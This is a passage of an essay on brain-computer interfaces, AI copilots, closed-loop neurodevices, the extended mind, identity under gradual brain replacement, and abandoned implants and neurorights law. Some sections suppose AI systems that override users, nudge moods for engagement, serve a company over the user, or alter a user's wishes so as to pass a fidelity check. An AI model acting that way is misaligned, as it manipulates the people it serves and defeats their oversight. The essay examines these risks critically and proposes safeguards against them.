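If the sense of agency comes largely from a match between what people intend and what then happens, a device could produce an intention, as Desmurget's electrodes did, and then carry it out. The person could feel fully in control of an action that the machine had begun. Neither experiment attempted this, and producing anything more complicated than an urge to move a hand may be very difficult.

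### Copilots that guess the aim

An AI can take over much of an action without sending signals into the brain. UCLA's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a study in Nature Machine Intelligence in which four people wore caps that recorded brain activity through the scalp. Three had no impairment, and the fourth was a man paralyzed from the waist down. Software turned the signals into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm, while an AI used a camera to infer what the person was trying to do and helped them do it.

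All four were significantly faster with the AI. With its help, the paralysed man used the arm to move four blocks to set places in about six and a half minutes, a task he could not finish without it. The bioengineer Eduardo Fernández says in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) that the man's cursor control was almost four times better. Fernández cautions that the study had only one patient and no control group, and the tasks did not imitate everyday life.

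He also explains why copilots work. Once somebody has decided to pick up a glass of water, the movements that follow are fairly predictable, so an AI can fill them in. The hard part is identifying the aim, which the AI infers from noisy, incomplete brain signals as well as from context and previous movements.

What happens after a wrong guess depends on how much of the control the AI has. Suppose, to take a simpler system than UCLA's, that an arm follows a weighted average of two commands, with a weight *w* on the AI's and 1 − *w* on the user's. The user steers left at full speed, and the AI, having guessed wrong, steers right at full speed. The arm then moves left at

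(1 − *w*) − *w* = 1 − 2*w*

of its full speed. If *w* is 0.3, it goes left at 40 per cent of full speed, so the user prevails but loses time. If *w* is 0.7, it goes right at 40 per cent of full speed, and the user can't stop it by steering, because they are already steering as hard as they can.

People with the weakest signals need the largest *w*. A man who can't complete a task alone benefits most from the AI's help and is least able to correct it. If the AI is steering a robotic arm, he can at least see the arm heading for the wrong block. If it moved his own muscles instead, and his brain responded as that of Serino's participant did, his motor cortex would start to reflect the wrong movement, and the AI might count that activity as evidence for its prediction. Designers could reduce the risk by giving the user a separate stop signal that works whatever the value of *w*.

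Users seem to care about who is in control. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* notes that highly autonomous systems can outperform direct control through a brain interface, but that users preferred to have more control, even if it meant doing the task somewhat worse.

### Devices that don't ask

In a closed loop, a device reads signals from the body or brain, selects a stimulus and delivers it without anyone's approval. It then measures the effect and starts again. A heart pacemaker works this way, and so does the AI that guides the cockroaches. Simple versions for the brain are already on sale (Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany, 2025). The FRENZ Brainband and the Elemind headband monitor brain activity during sleep and respond with sound.

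Asking the user before each intervention would often defeat the device's purpose. One that stops epileptic seizures, for example, has to act before the patient could answer. The user can approve the general policy but not each intervention, and can't easily check the interventions afterwards either. Unlike someone who types a wrong letter and sees it at once, the user of a closed loop doesn't see how the device interpreted their brain activity, may have no time to cancel its response, and may not be aware of the activity that prompted it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues fear that an AI set to maximise engagement could learn to nudge its users' moods, and that users would explain the results as their own choices. They accept that present systems can't read arbitrary thoughts, so their warning is about what future closed loops might do.

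They propose that such an AI should owe its user a fiduciary duty, like the one the law places on doctors and lawyers because their clients can't easily check their work. Under the duty of loyalty, the AI could not put its maker's profit, or anyone else's interests, above the user's welfare. The duty of care would require thorough testing and monitoring, and support for the user's ability to make informed decisions. The duty of confidentiality would limit who sees the brain data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want these duties written into law, and they also want developers to build them into the technology through a "guardian model" that restricts what the AI may do with brain signals.

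Their main example is a person with paralysis who controls a robotic arm. The AI may detect the brain preparing to reach before the person is aware of any intention. Under the proposal, the AI could then make the arm more responsive but could not move it until the conscious intention appeared. Under this rule, the agent in Bashkansky's imagined morning could have drafted a new graph but would have had to wait for a decision before using it. The AI would also regularly check its predictions against what the person consciously did. If they didn't match, it would recalibrate and give priority to the conscious signals.

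These rules are sensible for a device that reads from the brain but less adequate for one that writes to it, because an AI that had changed what its user wanted would predict the user's conscious choices very well and pass the check. Loyalty also becomes ambiguous. A lawyer's client has mostly settled wishes before they meet, but a device that alters wishes could serve the person as they were or as they have become. It could even change its user's wishes to ones that are easier to satisfy. The duty of care seems to rule this out, since it protects autonomy and covers long-term effects, but somebody would have to detect the change. That would probably take a record of what the user wanted beforehand and the view of someone other than the user and the device, such as the spouses in Merner's study, to compare it with.

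### How each case does on the four tests

In the table, a pass means that the test favours the person or animal over the machine and whoever operates it.

| Case | Goals | Choices | Overruling | Disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat steered by reward | Fail | Fail on the route | Fail, except at dangerous heights | Fail |
| Cockroach steered by light | Fail | Pass for most movements | Mostly fail | Fail |
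| Surgical patient given an urge to move | Fail, for that urge | Pass if only an urge, fail if the limb moves | Pass if only an urge, fail if the limb moves | Fail during the operation |
| Deep brain stimulation | Usually pass | Usually pass | Usually pass, sometimes only with a doctor's help | Pass with help, but symptoms return |
| Implant that reverses hand movements | Fail in the reversed trials | Fail in the reversed trials | Fail in the reversed trials | Pass between sessions |
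| Copilot for a robotic arm | Pass if it guesses the aim | Shared | Pass only if the AI's weight is small | Pass, at the cost of the AI's help |
| Closed loop in the brain | Depends on what its maker set it to do | Fail | Fail in the moment | Pass for a headband, harder for an implant |

Counting decisions is a poor way to tell who is in charge. The cockroach makes more than four-fifths of its own movements and still goes where the researchers want. The copilot makes many of the small movements, but the aim is still the user's.

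For any device that writes to the brain, a stricter test of goals has to compare what the machine does with what the person wanted before the stimulation began, or wants when it is off. This was easy with Talwar's rats, which behaved like ordinary rats again without their backpacks. It would be harder with a person who had used a device for years. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that the brain rewires itself around tools a person uses regularly, so switching the device off might no longer reveal what its user would have wanted without it.

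## Whether the machine becomes part of the person or replaces the person

For someone whose brain has rewired itself around a device, switching the device off might feel more like losing part of their mind than putting down a tool. Kurzweil would welcome such close integration, since he holds that people who merge with machines are still themselves. As the machine does more of the thinking, the person is growing if the machine is part of them, and gradually being replaced if it isn't.

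### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument for counting outside objects as part of a mind comes from *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), which compares two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address in it and walks there too.

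The extended mind thesis is that tools outside the skull can be literal parts of a person's mind. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers. If so, part of Otto's mind is outside his head.

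Clark and Chalmers say much the same about reasoning. A Tetris player can check whether a falling shape will fit by rotating it in the imagination, which takes about a second, or by pressing a button, which takes about three-tenths of a second. If an implant did the rotating, people would readily call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the head.

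Otto's notebook has four features that make it a convincing case:

1. It is constantly available, and he rarely acts without it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get information from it easily.
3. He automatically trusts what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers call the fourth feature "arguable" as a requirement, because people may pick up some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

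The list does not include speed. In another of their examples, Lucy's memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, but she still believes whatever she can recall without a struggle. If this is right, an AI could become part of someone without Musk's fast connection, and some people's phones may already be part of them.

Clark later called humans "natural-born cyborgs", because people have always built their thinking around things outside their bodies, such as written words. In a 2025 article on generative AI in Nature Communications, he argued that building hybrid thinking systems is basic human nature, which would make merging with AI the continuation of a very old habit. He also said, in an interview quoted by the education blogger Stephen Downes, that we will "routinely extend our minds using various forms of more personalized A.I."

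The thesis is still contested. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a thing can affect someone's thinking constantly without being part of it. According to a footnote in the original article, Clark and Chalmers are listed in order of how strongly they believed the central thesis, with Chalmers second. Their argument is about beliefs and reasoning, and they allow that experiences may depend on the brain alone.

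### An assistant with someone else's aims

Otto's notebook has no aims, but a company can train an AI assistant to keep its users subscribed or to favour an advertiser. Such an assistant could still satisfy most of the four conditions.

An AI assistant is constantly available as long as the service keeps running. According to New Scientist, Clark worries that people who extend their minds into online services become vulnerable if those services fail. The assistant is also easy to use, and Shaw and Nave found that people often trust it automatically. That trust helps the assistant qualify as part of their minds, but it would also make them easy to mislead.

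The assistant does worst on the criterion of past endorsement. Otto had at some point endorsed everything in his notebook, whereas an assistant composes answers that its user has never seen. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a new term for drawing and writing with such systems, because the machine contributes something between a person's intention and the result. It discusses risks including creative atrophy and an imbalance of power. *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion* would give the central role to consciousness instead of past endorsement, which concedes a good deal to people who think the mind is confined to the head.

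None of the four conditions concerns whose aims the object serves. Suppose a company secretly changes the address in Otto's notebook to 51st Street, where it has a shop. Clark and Chalmers describe a Twin Otto who wrote down 51st Street by mistake, and they conclude that he believes the museum is there. If the forged entry counts in the same way, the company has changed Otto's belief without touching his brain. Clark and Chalmers mention the case of a tampered notebook but don't settle it. They suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. That would strengthen Otto's complaint against the company, but it wouldn't help him notice the forgery.

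In their view, another human can also be part of someone's mind. The basketball coach John Wooden rarely remembered names, so his wife Nell supplied them for him in crowded lobbies at 36 national championships in a row. If she was part of his mind then, she also had aims of her own and could have left. Being part of a person's mind therefore doesn't require being under that person's direction.

It may also be unclear whose mind is being extended. Clark holds that human thinking is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound". *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes this line to challenge it, and suggests that the internet makes human-extended machine cognition possible. A traffic system that uses drivers' phones to locate jams might be a modest example, with the machine at the centre and the drivers as its sense organs. Clark's description suits Otto, whose brain still does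 most of the thinking, but it suits Kurzweil's future less well because the brain would do hardly any.

### Hostile scaffolding

Philosophers use "scaffolding" for outside things that change how hard a mental task is, such as a wall calendar or a slide rule. They usually mean helpful things. *Hostile Scaffolding* (Timms and Spurrett, 2021) argues that relying on scaffolding also leaves people open to exploitation, and that casinos already exploit people this way.

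By one definition, scaffolding is hostile if it changes a task in ways that harm the person doing it and serve someone else's interests. A calendar that wastes its owner's time is merely bad, even if a rival happens to benefit. It is hostile if the rival recommended it in the hope that it would waste the owner's time. Scaffolding is "deep" when a significant part of the mental work happens outside the person, as with a slide rule but not a road sign.

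Timms and Spurrett describe a system that the casino company Harrah's planned in 2005, which used each player's history to predict how much they could lose before they gave up. Shortly before this "pain point", an employee called a Luck Ambassador would arrive with vouchers. The most valuable players hated being interrupted, so casinos turned to less obtrusive methods, such as adding credits directly to the machine. Players could always leave, but the casino was using software and better information than they had to influence that decision against their interests.

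Slot machines mislead players about the odds. On early mechanical machines, players could roughly estimate their chance of winning by watching the reels. Since the 1980s, a chip has been able to choose the result from a much larger set of hidden positions, and the reels then display it. Suppose each of three reels shows ten stopping points, one of them a jackpot symbol. The chance of a jackpot appears to be one in 1,000 (10 × 10 × 10). If the chip picks from 50 hidden positions for each reel, only one of which leads to the jackpot symbol, the real chance is one in 125,000, which is 125 times lower than it appears.

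These examples show that deep hostile scaffolding exists, though not how common it is. The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that it is a serious problem, partly because many people share the same resources, which helps keep them reliable. That seems right for a printed map, since its users would soon discover a missing bridge. His argument is less reassuring for a personal AI, whose users each get different answers that they can't easily compare.

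Gamblers at least know that the machine belongs to the casino. Someone whose implant felt like their own thinking wouldn't have even that warning. Clark and Chalmers quote a science fiction novel in which a technician attunes the narrator, Zhang, to a computer system. Answers then begin to come to him even when he isn't plugged in, and he wonders how to tell "what is system and what is Zhang".

### What would have to survive

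Even a machine that served its user faithfully might end up replacing them. In *The Future of the Mind*, a short piece for the website Edge, Schneider imagines someone who gets a chip to improve their working memory, years later gets another to connect to the internet, and keeps going, and she asks, "At what point will you even be you?"

Her argument is roughly this:

1. A person survives a change only if whatever is essential to that person survives it.
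2. Philosophers disagree about what is essential.
3. On several of the leading theories, heavy enhancement could destroy it.
4. People who merge with AI might therefore end their lives without realising it, while a different being carries on in their place.

Schneider describes three of the theories in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from one of her books. On the bodily continuity theory, a person is a particular living brain and body, and their thinking cannot move to another material. On the psychological continuity theory, a person is a pattern of memories, abilities and ways of thinking, and the material doesn't matter. Kurzweil is attracted to this theory and compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks. On the third theory, the self is an illusion. There are thoughts and impressions but nobody who has them, so there is nobody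 who could survive a merger or fail to survive it.

Many religious people believe instead that a person has a soul. The International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican on doctrine, gives the Catholic version in *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026). In this view, the immortal soul unifies matter and organises it into a living body, so it is closely involved with that body and could not simply move to another.

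The theory of psychological continuity is the most favourable to merging, but it has a well-known difficulty with copies. Schneider illustrates it with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. The android has all his memories and takes over his property, but Jake is still lying in the scanner with his tumour, and the company sends him to the moon to die. If having Jake's psychological pattern were enough to be Jake, both would be him, but two separate beings can't be the same person.

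One remedy is to require that a person follow a continuous path through space and time as well as have the right pattern. Jake walks out of the scanner and the android appears somewhere else, so only the man with the tumour is Jake. Schneider points out that companies like the one in the novel would then have little to sell, since their customers would only be buying their own replacements.

### Replacing one per cent at a time

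Gradual replacement seems much less alarming than a scan. In an interview with Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Schneider imagines a shop in 2040 that sells a package called "Merge", which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Suppose surgeons instead spent those five years replacing the brain in place, swapping 1 per cent at a time for electronics that did exactly what the old tissue did. The patient would have an operation about every 18 days and notice no difference afterwards.

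| What a person is | After 1 operation | After 50 operations | After 100 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living brain and body | Same person | Unclear | That person is gone |
| A psychological pattern | Same person | Same person | Same person |
| A pattern with a continuous path | Same person | Same person | Same person |
| A soul that organises a living body | Same person | Unclear | Probably gone, as the living brain is |
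| Nobody | No one to survive | No one to survive | No one to survive |

If a patient has a hundred operations, each replacing 1 per cent of the brain, surviving the first is very weak evidence about the hundredth. People do survive the loss of more than 1 per cent of their brains, which suggests that no single operation could kill the patient. But the reasoning that a hundred operations therefore couldn't either would also prove that a heap of sand is still a heap after someone has removed every grain. Some philosophers also argue that the pace is irrelevant. If replacing the whole brain at once would end a person's life, doing it over five years might only make the loss harder to notice.

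Schneider notes that an adult has lost the matter that made up their body as a six-year-old, so defenders of bodily continuity also have to explain why new living tissue preserves a person and electronics would not. They usually answer that thought depends on living brain tissue. That may be true, but it is close to what they were supposed to establish.

The surgery could also pose a problem for the pattern theory. If the surgeons kept every piece of brain tissue they removed and put the pieces back together in their original arrangement, the resulting person could also claim to be the original, even though only the patient has a continuous path back to the person who existed before the surgery.

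If electronics can't be conscious, the patient's experience would disappear at some stage of the treatment, even though the patient would behave the same as before. Chalmers (2014) writes in *Mind Uploading* that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines "will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely". The hundredth operation is therefore relevant to anyone who hopes to keep up with AI by merging. In the same chapter, Chalmers gives one argument that people would survive uploading and another that they would not.

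The surgeons' replacement parts only do what the brain did before. Proponents of merging want a mind thousands of times more capable, which means changing the pattern that was supposed to survive. So even the theory most favourable to replacement doesn't guarantee that a person would survive enhancement. Schneider's 2008 paper *Future Minds* calls personal identity a "serious challenge to Transhumanism", the movement that favours enhancing humans through technology.

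Kurzweil could reply that a woman of forty can do many things she couldn't do at five, and nobody thinks the child died. This is a good reply to the claim that a large change must be fatal. But the woman developed from the child's own memories, habits and attachments. An AI that a company trained elsewhere and then connected to her brain would not have developed from her in that way, even if it had learned a great deal about her.

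### Parfit's answer

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity may not be what matters in survival. He imagined surgeons moving the two halves of one man's brain into two new bodies, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be him, because they are two people, and neither has a better claim than the other. Strictly speaking, then, he no longer exists. But he would be wrong to dread the operation as much as death, because each of the two people gives him everything he could want from survival.

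Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological links across time, such as memories, intentions and traits of character. Unlike identity, these links come in degrees. He called two stages of a life strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct links as a person normally has from one day to the next.

The hundred operations show how this works if the surgeons are slightly less than perfect. Suppose each operation preserves 99 per cent of the links with the original patient that still remain. After *n* operations the share left is

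0.99ⁿ,

which falls below half at the 69th operation and to 37 per cent at the hundredth. If each operation preserves 97 per cent, the share falls below half at the 23rd and ends at about 5 per cent. In both cases, the patient is strongly connected to the person of 18 days earlier at every stage. At the slower rate, the final patient still has a fair amount in common with the first. At the faster rate, they are almost strangers.

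For Parfit, someone considering a merger could therefore ask how much of what they cared about would continue, and how that compared with five ordinary years, instead of whether they would survive. This somewhat weakens Schneider's warning. It does little to help Kurzweil, though, because a merged being could be human and "still us" while keeping very few links to the person who agreed to the merger. Some people also care about identity itself. A husband whose wife has the hundred operations may want her back, however closely the new patient resembles her.

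### Whether anything human would be left

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote the Wired essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in 2000, partly in response to Kurzweil. In it he doubted that people who downloaded themselves into their technology would still be themselves, or even human. He thought robotic existence would be so unlike human life that the robots would in no sense be our children, and that our humanity might well be lost along the way. Joy offered no theory of identity to support this, but his worry doesn't depend on one, because a being could remember a human life perfectly and still have none of the needs, fears and attachments that made that life human.

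The philosopher Émile Torres calls merging a form of extinction. Torres (2026) argues in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* that uploaded minds would be a new species of "digital posthumans" who would have no bodies, would never age, and could share memories until it was hard to tell one individual from another. In Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Torres accuses Altman of saying, in effect, that humanity can avoid extinction only by going extinct.

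As evidence, Torres cites Altman's remark in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge was uploading brains to the cloud, and that he would love it. Two years later Altman signed up with Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve brains for this purpose. But he has also counted electrodes and close friendship with a chatbot as kinds of merging, though Torres doesn't accept the friendship as a true merge. In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". The charge of extinction is fair if everybody uploads, but it hardly applies to someone who has an implant and goes on living in a human body.

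A species can also go extinct without any of its members dying, as *Homo sapiens* would if everyone uploaded and the pattern theory were true. Someone who values the species would mourn it, though someone who values only the people in it might not. Torres's complaint about access is more persuasive, because it doesn't depend on any theory of identity. Most people would not choose to become software, and Torres doubts that the billionaires in control would offer them the chance.

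The International Theological Commission also fears a divided humanity, with an enhanced group above a "primitive" one doomed to die out, and no clear answer to who would assign people to each. Its deeper objection is to treating the body as raw material. It thinks people who remodel their bodies at will come to own a body instead of being one, and that the wish to escape human limits often begins in resentment of real life. It argues that dependence and vulnerability are part of every human life, including a good one.

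The Commission welcomes medical advances and asks that any enhancement balance what is technically possible with what is "humanly sensible". This request gives a patient with a pacemaker no reason to worry. Readers who don't believe in souls can reject the Commission's account of what makes a person one being and still accept much of what it says about the body.

### Surviving without being in charge

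Whether a person survives and whether that person is in charge are separate matters. A gambler who has been at the same machine for ten hours is certainly the person who sat down at it. A patient could come through all hundred operations with memories and character intact, and an AI could then begin to steer them through the reward pathway, as Talwar's team steered the rats. That patient would have survived according to the pattern theory but would be subordinate according to the four tests of control. Some of the Parkinson's patients had the opposite complaint. They felt estranged from themselves even though no machine was pursuing aims of its own.

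The operations could also produce a successor who is free but is not the original patient. Suppose bodily continuity is the right theory of personal identity, so that the patient is gone by the hundredth operation. The being that wakes up might pass all four tests, but the person who agreed to the operations to stay in charge would not be there to benefit.

Some people would be satisfied even if the machine replaced them. Schneider observes that someone who thinks the self is an illusion might still want to enhance themselves to bring a more intelligent successor into the world. *Instrumental succession* argues that people should pursue a merger. It also argues that the merger has already begun, because language models are built from human thought and reflect human values. This is a reason to think of such a successor as an heir, but people don't usually expect to live on as their heirs,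 even if they are fond of them.

Kurzweil's argument holds only if the machine becomes part of the person and then serves that person's ends. Clark and Chalmers make the first condition more plausible than it may sound, but they leave the second open. Obedience isn't enough to meet the second, because an AI could faithfully carry out every order after someone else had started giving them.

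## Who owns the machine half and who can switch it off

The person giving the orders might work for the company or government that maintains the machine. An implant needs batteries, spare parts, software and technicians, so an outside supplier can end the partnership between human and machine by withdrawing them. Two companies have already left patients without this support, in both cases because they ran out of money.

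### The Second Sight retinal implants

The Californian company Second Sight made the Argus II, an implant that gave blind people crude sight. A camera on a pair of glasses sent video to a processing unit, which reduced it to a pattern of 60 pixels. The glasses beamed the pattern to electrodes in the eye. More than 350 people received the implant. One of them, Terry Byland, could make out people's arm movements and the white stripes of a crosswalk.

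In July 2019 Second Sight told its users that it was giving up the Argus II eye implant to work on a brain implant, but would keep supporting them for years. Eight months later it ran out of money, laid off most of its staff and sold almost everything it had, including its shelves. It didn't tell the users, according to *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (Strickland and Harris, 2022).

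Ross Doerr, who received his implant in 2019, was expecting a software upgrade when he phoned his vision therapist. She told him that the company had just laid her off and that he would not get the upgrade. His doctor later wanted an MRI scan to check for a brain tumour, but Doerr could not find out whether the scan was safe with the implant. He said that lifetime support turns out to last for "the life of the company making the promise".

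Strickland and Harris (2022) recount in *How an investigation gave voice to people whose bionic eye implants went obsolete* that Second Sight offered its remaining spare glasses and processing units after the two journalists began contacting users. The company did not offer to repair or replace the implants themselves. In 2022 it merged with a maker of drug implants, and a subsidiary called Cortigent took over the brain implant, according to Neurotech Reports' *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics*.

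The collapse did not switch off anyone's implant. Byland's still worked in 2022, and another user, Barbara Campbell, had permanently lost her artificial sight in 2013, while the company was still in business. But in 2020 users lost any assurance that someone could deal with a fault. They could end the connection at any time by taking off the glasses, but they could not make sure it kept working.

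### The patient who wanted to keep her implant

*Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (Kenneally, 2021) describes how Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, lost a brain implant that still worked. In 2010, when she was 49, Leggett joined the first human trial of the implant, which was made by the Seattle company NeuroVista. A surgeon laid a strip with 16 electrodes across the surface of her brain and ran wires from it to a transmitter in her chest. Computers in a laboratory learned the patterns that preceded her seizures. When the system predicted a seizure, a handheld unit showed a red light, and she took medication in time to prevent it.

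The device only read Leggett's brain. It served her goals, she decided what to do about its warnings and she could ignore it, so she did well on three of the four tests. She also came to regard it as part of herself. "The device became me," she told Frederic Gilbert, the philosopher who had interviewed the Parkinson's patients.

NeuroVista spent $70 million on the technology and the trial, then could not find more investors. In 2013 Leggett's neurologist told her that the implant would have to come out, because the company would not be there to help if the battery ran out, a lead broke or the site became infected. She and her husband tried to buy it and offered to remortgage their house, according to the MIT Technology Review article quoted in jmason.ie's *A brain implant changed her life* (2024). They failed, and surgeons removed the implant. She wept when Kenneally asked about it more than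 six years later.

*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) describes lasting traumatic harm in one patient after surgeons removed her implant, and calls it the first reported case of its kind. For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the fifteen patients in the same trial. Four felt more in control with the device, one ignored its signals, and one felt she had no control at all. Kenneally also met Hannah Galvin, whose device correctly warned her of up to a hundred tiny seizures a day that she hadn't known about. Galvin became depressed and was enormously relieved to have it removed. A rule that implants must always stay in, or always come out, would have been bad for either Galvin or the patient in the 2023 paper.

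Surgeons need a patient's consent to remove an implant, but a company can refuse to support it, as Tubig and Gilbert (2023) explain in *The Trauma of Losing Your Own Identity Again*. Leggett therefore had the formal right to refuse removal but no good alternative to it. Buying the device would not have helped much, because only the company could adjust its settings or replace its batteries. Pacemaker patients are much better off because any hospital with a cardiology service can look after them.

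For Leggett and the Argus II users, the result of the disconnection test depended on a third party, and a merged person could lose far more than they did. If the machine part did nearly all of the thinking, as Kurzweil forecasts, a company that ended the service would take away most of the person's mind and could keep serving everyone else. Whether widespread ownership would spread power, as Musk hopes, therefore depends on who maintains the implants as well as how many people have them.

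### How dependence could grow

People with implants already depend on software they can't inspect. If NeuroVista had made the red light come on more readily, Leggett would have taken more medication without knowing why. A company that also sold the medication would have had a reason to make that change. Nobody has accused NeuroVista of anything like this, and an update that secretly changes what a user wants is also hypothetical.

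Leggett and Campbell lost the abilities their devices had given them. It would be worse to lose abilities that a person had before the implant. There is some evidence that relying on technology outside the body can cause this kind of loss. For example, the doctors who had used AI for endoscopy became worse at doing it without AI. It is a guess, though a reasonable one, that implants would have the same effect. Someone who had relied on an implant to remember things for twenty years might well have a poor memory without it.

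Subscription terms already govern access to some brain data, but an implant that stops working when its user misses a payment is still conjecture. The American company Emotiv sells a headset called Insight that records brain activity through the scalp. *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* (Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, 2024) reports that users had to accept Emotiv's terms to get the full use of the device. They also needed a paid "PRO" account to export their own recordings, which otherwise stayed in Emotiv's cloud. But other products already stop working when their makers withdraw support, and Sandberg's *Your eyes will be discontinued* compares the Argus II to them.

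Some employers already use neurotechnology on their workers, according to the interview *Nita Farahany on the neurotechnology already being used to convict criminals*. Pressure on workers to get an implant is still conjecture, but it would not require an employer's order if colleagues with implants did noticeably better work and won the promotions.

Companies also routinely receive brain data remotely, as NeuroVista's laboratory and Emotiv's cloud did. An intruder, or a government that demanded access, could read whatever was stored there. Taking control of a person's implant would be far more serious. Talwar's team steered rats from a laptop, but nobody is known to have done this to a person against their will. The British, Canadian and German national commissions for UNESCO count surveillance, coercion and military use among the risks of neurotechnology (UK National Commission for UNESCO,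 2026).

### What the law protects

A law might protect data about the brain, protect people from having their thoughts altered, or guarantee continued access to a device. Most of the new laws protect data, so they would not have helped Leggett or Doerr.

Chile went further than most countries in October 2021 by amending its constitution. The amendment requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires legislators to specially protect brain activity and information derived from it. It therefore covers brain data and, at least in principle, technology that alters thought, but it does not mention keeping a device running.

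Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped propose the amendment, then sued Emotiv over his own Insight headset. He complained that the company kept users' brain data for research even after they closed their accounts. Emotiv replied that he had consented and that its research data were anonymous. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that storing his data had violated his mental integrity and privacy, and ordered Emotiv to delete the data. It also told the health and customs authorities to make sure sales and use of the headset complied with the law.

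The health authority concluded in 2024 that the headset was not a medical device, because Emotiv did not sell it to diagnose or treat anyone. The headset therefore fell outside the authority's ordinary powers. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* points out that this leaves no clear regulator for what software infers from brain signals, such as a score for concentration. A bill with more detailed rules had passed the Senate and was before the lower house in April 2026.

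UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It urges governments to protect mental privacy, ensure fair access to treatment and prevent misuse at work, and it warns of products that influence behaviour or foster dependency, according to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*. The Recommendation covers devices from design to disposal but is not legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*. Ensuring fair access to treatment is also different from promising that a device already in someone's head will keep working.

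At least four U.S. states (Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut) have added neural data to their privacy laws since 2024. Colorado generally requires companies to get consent before processing such data, while California lets consumers limit how companies use it. Three senators introduced the federal MIND Act in September 2025. It would order the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies handle neural data and recommend rules, but would not itself give users new rights over their devices. The Food and Drug Administration approved the Argus II in 2013, but the company later stopped supporting it.

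| Measure | Brain data | Freedom from altered thought | Continued access to a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's amendment (2021) | Protected | Protected in principle | Not covered |
| Chile's Supreme Court ruling (2023) | Deletion ordered | Mental integrity upheld, but only in a case about data | Not covered |
| UNESCO's Recommendation (2025) | Urged | Urged | Fair access to treatment urged |
| US state privacy laws (since 2024) | Protected | Not covered | Not covered |
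| MIND Act (introduced 2025) | To be studied | No new right | No new right |

Rules on medical research come closest to guaranteeing continued access. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, calls for participants to keep a treatment that helped them and that they still need. But according to *Expanding the mind and rights of patients with implantable BCIs* (Cassinadri and Ienca, 2024), companies and researchers have no legal duty to maintain an implant after a trial unless the trial agreement includes one, and it usually doesn't.

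### Whether people need new rights

Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, has campaigned for "neurorights", including rights to mental privacy and mental identity. He told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the Chilean ruling was "a real foot in the door for future brain jurisprudence".

Cassinadri and Ienca apply the idea to Leggett. They argue that she lost control over her mental life, and that her consent to the operation was not really free, because keeping an unsupported implant would have put her in danger. If her mind extended into the device, as Otto's may have extended into his notebook, the operation removed part of her mind. If her mind was only in her brain, she still lost something her thinking depended on and suffered for it. Either way, they conclude, the loss violated her rights to cognitive liberty, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The argument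 is attractive because it doesn't depend on settling where a mind ends.

Critics object that neurorights duplicate existing rights. Stanford Law School reports that some commentators think ordinary privacy and data-protection law could have supported much of the ruling against Emotiv. Chile's 1999 data law already lets people cancel or block the use of their personal data. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues, who favour neurorights, accept that the court could have used existing law to treat brain data as sensitive. But they reply that such laws protect separate pieces of information and are less suited to protecting what a company can work out by combining them.

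The critics have a good case on data but a weaker one on altered thought, since a company could delete every recording and still change what a user wanted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that privacy laws mostly control who sees data and do little to prevent subconscious nudges. Existing law gave Leggett almost nothing on continued access, so a right to it would not duplicate existing protections.

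But even a strong right to maintenance does little for patients if the company has no money. A government could require companies to set money aside before the first operation. If upkeep cost $20,000 a year for each of NeuroVista's 15 patients, the total over thirty years would be $9 million, compared with the $70 million the company spent. The real cost could be much higher, because even a few patients need a specialist team, and the requirement would prevent some trials from starting. Leggett might then have missed the three years she had with the device. A cheaper measure would be to require companies to use standard batteries and connectors, and to release their software if they fail, so that another company or hospital could take over the maintenance.
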